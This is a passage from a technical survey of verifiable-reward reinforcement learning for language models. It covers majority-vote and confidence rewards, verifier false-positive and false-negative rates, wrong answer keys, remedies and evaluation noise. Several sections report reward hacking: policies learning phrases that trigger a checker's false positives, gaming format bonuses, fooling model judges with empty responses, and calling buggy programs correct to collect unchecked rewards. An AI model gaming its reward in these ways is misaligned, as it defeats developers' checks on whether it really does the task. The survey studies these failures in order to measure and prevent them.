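Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem because it gives the largest advantages to the labels with the least support. An answer with two votes out of eight gets +1.73 per rollout, while one with seven votes gets +0.38. When Yu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the normalisation in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. They also found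 that very common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable. Their full method leaves out the unpredictable answers, uses fixed advantages of +1 and −1, and ends with SFT on responses that agree with the majority. It raised the average over three benchmarks from 45.9% to 52.9%, but all except 1.1 points of that gain came from the SFT stage.

#### Why long runs collapse

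*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives the effect of majority voting on a single problem. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training on the current label continued until the policy reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

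This multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84 over three updates, and it approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but less far. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so training strengthens the policy's initial preference, which helps on problems where that preference is right and does harm on the rest. The same paper trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its first answer, whether or not it was correct.

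When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, each update makes the correct answer less likely, until the policy almost never produces it and later votes cannot recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this loss. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its results, three models between them lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, stayed flat or rose. Average pass@1 hid the losses because the models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve.

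On a large problem set, the updates also change how the policy behaves in general. The reward requires only agreement, so a policy that answered 0 to every question would earn the full reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested many settings with Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO's 17,000 problems. Nearly all of them eventually made the model worse, and even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

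Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. According to the paper, a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. Its measurements fit this explanation, since the policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. This may be why voting worked on AIME's 30 questions. Scores on AIME 2024 and another competition set improved even when almost all the majority labels for the 32 training problems were wrong, so that gain can't have come from learning correct answers.

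An outside check can correct a wrong answer that would win a majority vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. Gupta and Joshi note that this beat plain voting for all 15 pairs of model and benchmark, although only 25 to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right. Discarding every response the tool rejected made the results worse. Another method rewards the majority answer only if a model can prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained on the true answers.

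### The policy's own probabilities

A reward can also come from the policy's confidence, which requires neither a reference nor a vote. The simplest version is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. This reward strongly favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the responses became too short.

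Other versions average over the tokens, so response length no longer affects the reward. One rewards low entropy, meaning that the policy is nearly certain of each next token. The model filled its responses with repeated text, because a phrase is easy to predict once the policy has started repeating it. A third measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the policy's predictions and a uniform distribution over all tokens. Performance declined more slowly with this reward, at about the same rate as with majority voting. All these rewards depend on confidence being correlated with correctness, so they can't correct a confident mistake.

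If a reference answer exists but no program can reliably compare other answers with it, the reward can be computed from the policy's probabilities instead. The VeriFree method has the policy write its reasoning, then uses the probability that it would give the reference answer next as the reward. If that probability is 0.3, sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which has the same average and less random variation.

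Like string comparison, this method gives no credit for correct answers written differently from the reference. If the reference is 1/2, and the policy would write "0.5" with probability 0.9 and "1/2" with probability 0.08, the reward is 0.08 although the policy is right 98% of the time. Long reference answers also get low scores, because the token probabilities are multiplied and each additional token lowers the product. A related method, RLPR, avoids this length problem by averaging the token probabilities instead. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR scored about 0.90 at separating correct from incorrect responses to general questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. These methods are most useful for short factual answers outside mathematics, where wording varies too much for rules but a reference is available.

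### Binary and continuous rewards

A binary reward is either 1 or 0, while a continuous reward can also take values in between, such as the share of unit tests passed or the overlap between the region a model marks in an image and the correct one. Wu and colleagues used a continuous reward for long random calculations, giving partial credit for answers close to the right number.

The main argument for continuous rewards is that they can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones when every rollout fails. If one of eight failed programs passes six of ten tests and the others pass two each, rewarding the share of tests passed gives the first program 0.6 and the others 0.2, whereas a binary reward gives all eight 0. This matters most early in training and on hard problems.

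The main argument against partial credit is that it may reward something other than progress. A program can pass six tests out of ten by handling only the trivial inputs. Verma trained a search agent on the word overlap between its answers and the references. The reward gave the agent something to learn from, but no other component discouraged needless searches. The agent issued large numbers of them, and training collapsed.

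GRPO's normalisation can also inflate tiny differences. If seven rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct rollout among eight gets with a binary reward. Binary rewards don't produce such near-ties, but developers who use a continuous reward have good reason to leave out the division, as the Olmo 3 team did.

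Verma advises using a binary reward once the policy sometimes succeeds, and a continuous one when it always fails or when the score measures the goal itself, as image overlap does. This advice seems sensible, though it rests mainly on Verma's own runs with fairly small models. When every attempt in a group fails, another option is to choose easier problems, which keeps the reward simple.

### Format, length and unfinished responses

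Developers often add a small bonus for following the required format, so that the answer checker can find the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a boxed answer earns another 0.2. If all eight rollouts are wrong but two of them box their answers, those two each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only two correct answers under a binary reward. The policy quickly learns to use the box. After that, the bonus is the same for every rollout and no longer affects the update, but it still raises the reported reward. Verma describes runs in which the format reward reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero.

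Verma's solution is to multiply the format score by the correctness score, so that a wrong answer scores zero however well it is formatted. This reward doesn't help the policy learn the format, so a short round of SFT has to teach it first. Logging each component separately also shows whether a rising reward comes from format or from correct answers.

Length penalties discourage needlessly long reasoning. DAPO's penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to one point at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. When every rollout in a group is correct, such a penalty makes length the only source of difference in reward, and the policy learns to be brief. It also favours the shortest response when every rollout is wrong, and that may be the one where the model abandoned the problem earliest. Applying the penalty only to correct responses avoids rewarding short wrong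 answers.

A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so the checker gives it 0 even if the reasoning was sound. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, the limit was 256 tokens and every response hit it, so the model had nothing to learn from. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward rose to 2.96, out of a maximum of roughly 3.

When raising the limit takes too much compute, the developer can leave unfinished responses out of the update. This avoids penalizing good reasoning but removes any pressure to finish. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that leaving out unfinished responses helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. This makes sense because a response that is unfinished after a very long limit is more likely to have gone wrong.

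### Choosing a reward

The check that fits the task and uses the fewest resources is usually a good place to start. The direction of a reward's errors depends on its type, what exactly it tests and who wrote it.

| Reward | What it needs | Cost | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A reference answer in a standard form | Very low | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
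| Direct check of a property | A program that can test the answer | Low, once written | Accepts answers that exploit an incomplete test |
| Unit tests | Tests and a sandbox | Low to moderate | Accepts faulty programs; tests written by a model often reject correct ones |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the problem | Low to run, high to formalise | Accepts valid proofs of the wrong statement |
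| Judge with a reference | A reference answer and a second model | One model call per response | Accepts wrong answers |
| Rubric | A list of criteria and a judge | One or more model calls per response | Accepts unmet criteria and ignores anything not listed |
| Process reward | A model trained on labelled steps | High to train, moderate to run | Accepts steps that only look sound |
| Majority vote | Many responses per problem | Extra responses | Accepts popular wrong answers |
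| Policy's confidence | Token probabilities | Very low | Accepts confident wrong answers |
| Probability of the reference | A reference answer and token probabilities | Low | Gives too little credit to correct answers in other words |

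## Measuring a reward's errors and what they do to training

A verifier can accept a wrong response or reject a correct one, and researchers measure the rate of each mistake separately. The harm to training depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their rates. A policy can learn from a verifier that is often wrong at random, but it can lose nearly all its ability when trained with one that makes fewer mistakes in a predictable way.

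### Two error rates and J

Let r* be the reward that a response deserves, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that it rejects a correct one:

ρ+ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0)

ρ− = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1)

A wrong response therefore earns ρ+ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

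E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r*

Every rollout gets the first term, ρ+, whether it is right or wrong, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The factor in front of r* remains:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the average reward for a correct response minus the average reward for a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

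*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers on MATH-500. According to the rates given by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50.

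GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct rollouts then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. Suppose the policy is right a quarter of the time, as in the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight. With a perfect verifier, the gap is 1 / 0.433 = 2.31, the difference between +1.73 for correct rollouts and −0.58 for wrong ones. The gap is 2.15 with the rule-based checker and 1.01 with the judge. At this policy accuracy, 55% of the responses the judge accepts are wrong, but correct responses still have a higher average advantage than wrong ones.

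### Measuring the rates

To measure the rates, a developer samples the policy's own responses, records the verifier's verdict on each, and has experts or a more reliable checker label each one correct or wrong. The share of wrong responses that the verifier accepted estimates ρ+, and the share of correct responses that it rejected estimates ρ−. The sample needs enough wrong and correct responses to make both estimates precise. For example, if 200 responses include 50 correct ones and the verifier rejects five of those, the estimate of ρ− is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

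Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of only rejected responses, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 were correct. This share depends on how good the policy is, so it is not a false-negative rate. With the MATH-500 rule checker, 3% of rejections would be mistakes if the policy were right 25% of the time, and 48% if it were right 90% of the time. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, also depends on the policy. The same MATH-500 judge would have a precision of 45% with the weaker policy and 96% with the stronger one.

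The error rates can also change during training, so the developer should measure them at the start and the end. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. That experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and few researchers have tracked the error rates of a verifier with reference answers during a training run.

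### Measured rates for checkers, tests and judges

The rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, with J calculated from them. The samples differ, so the table doesn't rank the verifiers.

| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
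| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The share of correct answers that a rule-based checker accepts varies greatly with the subject and the checker's settings. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers accepted 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on reference answers that had been rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

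Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect code. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were incorrect, so the larger set also had faults.

Judges can do much worse on responses meant to fool them than on ordinary ones. As judges, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted an average of 80.6% of short responses with no real content, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted 14.6%. An error rate measured on ordinary responses may therefore be a poor estimate of a judge's errors later in training, when the policy has learned to produce whatever the judge accepts.

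### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The policy can neither cause nor avoid such errors. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and falls if J is negative. A smaller positive J slows learning but, with unlimited training, leads to the same final accuracy.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

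| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. J/σ may explain the difference. When the policy solves 13% of the problems, σ is about 0.19 if the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones, so the same J produces a larger gap when the errors are false negatives. The order reverses once the policy solves more than half the problems. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K's easier problems, which this reversal may explain.

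Researchers disagree about whether longer training recovers the lost accuracy. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes over the data, too early to tell. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that on GSM8K the gap persisted even with many more rollouts per problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that random errors lead to a strictly worse final policy. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement to a commonly used penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty balances a weaker reward signal sooner, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result when the penalty is included, but their experiments omitted it.

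Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and flipped all the rewards in a group at once, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The average score was 0.890 without flips, stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups flipped, and was two points lower at 30%. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at 20% the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one and points the same way. Flipping individual rollouts can change which responses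 in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without flips. J was 0.8 in both cases, so J doesn't fully describe even random errors. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% group flips the 95% interval for the difference from training without flips ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

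### Wrong answer keys

Some errors affect only particular problems. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier always rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong reference answer. For that problem, ρ− is 1 and J equals −ρ+, which is negative if the policy ever gives the reference answer. A dataset with 10% wrong reference answers can have a high average J while training makes the policy worse at one problem in ten.

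Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with a set of mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier researchers had used the set as an example of completely wrong labels. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the answers, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a rule-based checker and a model judge removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems.

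They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with the wrong keys. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC, an easier competition, than with correct keys. When 10% of the problems had wrong keys, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. The model trained on wrong keys nevertheless had a 149% higher average training reward, because the keys were mistakes it already tended to make and could easily match. After this training, it could solve a narrower range of problems in several attempts than the untrained model could.

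According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, a wrong key affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. If it never does, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from that key. But when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Presumably the few rewards went to responses that matched by chance, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

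Zhu and Kang's last experiment used naturally occurring mistakes. They found errors in 372 of 600 sampled training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version.

Errors tied to particular problems can also be almost harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which MBPP's incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not found a general way to exploit the tests.

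### False positives that the policy can learn to produce

A reward's errors do the most damage when a feature of the response triggers a false positive, because a policy that can produce that feature at will can earn the reward on every problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using sums of three to six decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps with an exact checker, then repeated the training with added rules that made the checker accept some wrong answers.

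After training with the exact checker, pass@1 was 85.6%. When the checker also accepted any response that contained a certain word, pass@1 was 0.6%, far below the untrained model's 20.6%. Accepting a different word instead gave 64.3%, and accepting any answer within 10% of the correct one gave 69.2%. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered pass@1 only to 82.2%.

The two words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. The first usually appeared when the model made up a result instead of calculating it, so rewarding the word made real calculation less common. The second was a harmless addition to an otherwise normal solution. Once nearly every response contained it, every rollout in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped, but the model kept the skill it had already learned.

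Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

Here t is a word or phrase, and A* is the advantage that a response would get from a perfect verifier. A negative C(t) means that responses with the phrase tend to be worse than others. In 51 training runs of Olmo 3 7B, each with a different three-word phrase, the outcome depended on both C(t) and how often the phrase appeared before training.

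| Conditional advantage | Share of responses with the phrase before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

In the first row, J started at about 0.85, much better than the MATH-500 judge's 0.50, but the model still lost almost all its ability. In the second row, the phrase was rarer and disappeared before the policy could benefit from it.

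Lowering a checker's initial error rate can make the trained model worse. This happened when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both, probably because this pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

Predictable false negatives were much less harmful. A checker that rejected every response in English started with a false-negative rate close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. A policy can avoid this kind of error by changing its style, but that doesn't help if the checker rejects every answer to a class of problems.

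Some tasks also make false positives unavoidable. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) had models judge whether programs contained a bug. A model that reported a bug had to give an input on which the program failed, which a test could confirm. No number of tests can prove a program correct, so a model that called a program correct always received a reward, b, even if the program was faulty. A model that looked for the bug in a faulty program received r if it found it, which happened with probability p, so its average reward was p·r. A simple comparison suggests that the model will keep looking when p·r is greater than b. For one code model, p was 0.735, so the threshold for r was 1.36 times b. No run above this threshold ended in collapse, but at three times the threshold, two code models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

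Another experiment compared the real check with a random check, which rewarded reported bugs at random and gave the same average reward at the start. In a version of the task based on logical proofs, with p·r slightly below b, all four runs with the real check recovered from an early decline, while all four with the random check collapsed. The real check gave more reward as the model improved, but the random check did not.

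Similar failures occur with judges that no one deliberately weakened. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs against a model judge collapsed, mostly into responses with no solution. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge and another with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The first reached 0.871 on MBPP, while the second peaked at 0.704 and then declined as its judge's scores rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run.

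Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a way to predict such failures before training. Their models explained automated access decisions by listing the facts responsible, and a program could compute exactly which facts mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the listed facts were enough to justify the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. By the end of training with this verifier, the average reward it gave was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

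Before training, the team gave each verifier pairs of explanations and measured how often it scored the worse one higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The verifier that did not penalize irrelevant facts scored the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. A verifier with heavy random errors did so 30.8% of the time, but it only weakened learning, whereas training with the first led the model to add irrelevant facts. The direction of a verifier's errors was therefore important for predicting its effect on training. All the models were small, and the size of the damage varied widely when the team repeated the experiment.

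### Good enough or destructive

The experiments by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang involve different errors, which is why the titles of their papers seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues chose at random which rewards to flip each time a problem came up, so the mistakes partly cancelled out over training. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that rewarded the same mistake on every pass. The model already tended to make that mistake, and more training on such a key strengthens it.

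The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped verdicts at random at a rate of 40%. When half the problems had wrong answer keys, the training methods that Zhu and Kang tested scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Zhu and Kang call the earlier evidence of robustness invalid, which is fair for experiments that used the mislabelled set but doesn't apply to random flips of a correct verdict. Plesner and colleagues state that their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold or robustness to persistent errors. Neither paper covers the worst case in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where a small initial error rate grew because the policy learned to trigger the error.

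### Remedies

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for the errors if they are random. Solving the formula for E[r̃ | r*] gives a corrected reward of (r̃ − ρ+) / J. For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted response would get (1 − 0.336) / 0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one −0.336 / 0.502 = −0.67. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. When J is small, the corrected rewards become large and the updates erratic. The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Cai and colleagues propose a second version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small model recheck some of the rule-based checker's rejections.

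The table lists the main remedies and the errors researchers have tried them on. Results without a citation come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Remedy | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the update | False negatives caused by answer format | Score of 31.2, against 20.4 without correction |
| Correcting the update | Wrong answer keys | No consistent gain, even with the true error rates (Zhu and Kang) |
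| Rechecking rejected answers with a small model | A rule-based checker's false negatives | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
| Rechecking the answer key | Wrong answer keys | Gain of 5.7 to 12.1 points on database queries (Zhu and Kang) |
| Repairing the 18 weakest test suites | Incomplete unit tests | Removed about half of the false positives |
| Training the judge on known exploits | False positives that the policy had discovered | Prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found more weaknesses |
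| Using an exact checker on some steps | False positives that the policy could learn | One step in ten largely prevented plateaus; preventing collapse took one in two (Egashira and colleagues) |
| Paying more for checked answers at first, then less | Verdicts that pay without a check | At least 67% honest verdicts, against 4 to 15% (Bottman and Oblomkov) |

No one has shown that a single remedy works against all three kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against learnable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A better verifier may also improve training less than its accuracy would lead one to expect. One trained answer checker was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of responses but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

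### What to report about a verifier

Results are hard to compare when papers describe the verifier only briefly. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting:

- the verifier's name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and the grader used for the final evaluation;
- both error rates, or an estimate of J and its uncertainty, measured on the policy's responses early and late in the run;
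- whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, with separate tests for false positives and false negatives;
- how a model judge handles responses designed to fool it;
- a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, for both the final and the best saved version of the model.

The last item requires a reliable checker or human labels, which may be too expensive to use at every step. Checking a small sample at intervals costs much less and can still reveal a large gap between the reward and the true success rate in time to stop the run.

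## Measuring the gain from training

Developers usually measure a model's improvement by testing it on the same benchmark before and after training and subtracting the first score from the second. Even when the reward is sound, the result also depends on luck, on how many attempts each model gets, and on whether the test suits the untrained model as well as the trained one.

### Scoring repeated attempts

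A reasoning model samples its tokens at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Developers estimate it by averaging the scores of k attempts at each question, and call the result avg@k. Avg@64 therefore measures the same quantity as a single run, with less noise. Majority voting, or maj@k, grades only the most common final answer among k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

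To estimate pass@k, the developer generates n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the standard formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all sets of k responses that contain no correct one. With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8, the fraction is 3,003 / 12,870 = 0.23, so pass@8 is 0.77, while pass@1 is 2/16 = 0.125. With p = 0.125, the simpler expression 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 0.66. This expression is too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

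A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can distinguish models with the same pass@1. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with the same model after GRPO training on DAPO's problems. The table shows the results on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

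| Metric | Question it answers | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often is a single attempt right? | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| maj@16 | How accurate is the most common answer, if nobody can check the attempts? | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| pass@16 | How often would someone with a reliable checker find a correct answer among 16? | 30.0% | 40.0% |

Majority voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, voting will usually succeed when the wrong answers are scattered, but when one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more votes make failure more likely. Pass@k also matters for training, since pass@8 is the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes at least one correct answer to learn from.

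### Error bars

With one attempt per question, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. At 50% accuracy, that is ±18 points on AIME's 30 questions, ±7 on GPQA Diamond and ±4.4 on MATH-500. The formula is only approximate, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer. For a model that gets none of 30 questions right, the formula gives an interval of ±0, although a model that can solve one such question in ten would get none right 4% of the time.

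*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the error into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because the model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because another set of questions from the same source would have been slightly easier or harder than the set in the test. More attempts per question reduce only the prediction noise.

Suppose a model always solves ten AIME problems, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time. One attempt at each problem gives the usual interval of ±18 points. With 64 attempts at each, the interval shrinks to ±14.7, and no number of attempts would bring it below ±14.6. If the developer cares only about these 30 problems, going from one attempt to 64 shrinks the interval from ±10 points to ±1.3. Papers that base error bars on repeated runs usually report this second kind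 of interval, which leaves out the data noise.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found that a model's score on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points from one run to another. They recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size. Even when averaged over runs, the same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

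Data noise matters less when two models are compared on the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores. A paired analysis takes the difference between the models on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis treats their scores as independent, and by 8 points if it pairs them. Combining pairing with averaging over many attempts lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

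Repeated sampling and pairing don't show whether a training method would work a second time, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the standard version on AIME. In the main experiment, the new method's pass@1 was 8.6%, against 7.6% for the standard version. With two other seeds, it was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower than the standard version's. At pass@256, the new method was ahead with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many training runs, and few developers can afford to train a large model that many times. A single run can still show that one particular model improved, which is enough for a customer choosing between two models.

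### Weak baselines

A gain is a difference, so anything that lowers the score before training makes the gain larger. The prompt is a common cause. A chat template wraps the question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their template, whereas a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with none. RLVR also accustoms the policy to whatever prompt the developer uses in training, and a test with that prompt then favours the trained model. (The choice of template matters again in the experiments that reward Qwen2.5 models at random.)

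A token limit has a similar effect if the untrained model rambles past it and the trained one has learned to finish in time. An answer extractor does too if it requires a format the base model was never taught. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved some scores by as much as 15 points.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below the one published by the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. In several, even the score after training was below that published figure. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49% on MATH-500 and reported that training on true answers added 28.8 points, for a final score of about 78%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model before this training at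 64.3%. Starting from that score, the gain would be about 13.5 points.

That subtraction mixes two evaluation set-ups. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of the analysis, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score by the same 15 points. The analysts replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released, so nobody could check. The analysis therefore shows that the size of the gains was unknown, but it cannot show that there were no gains.

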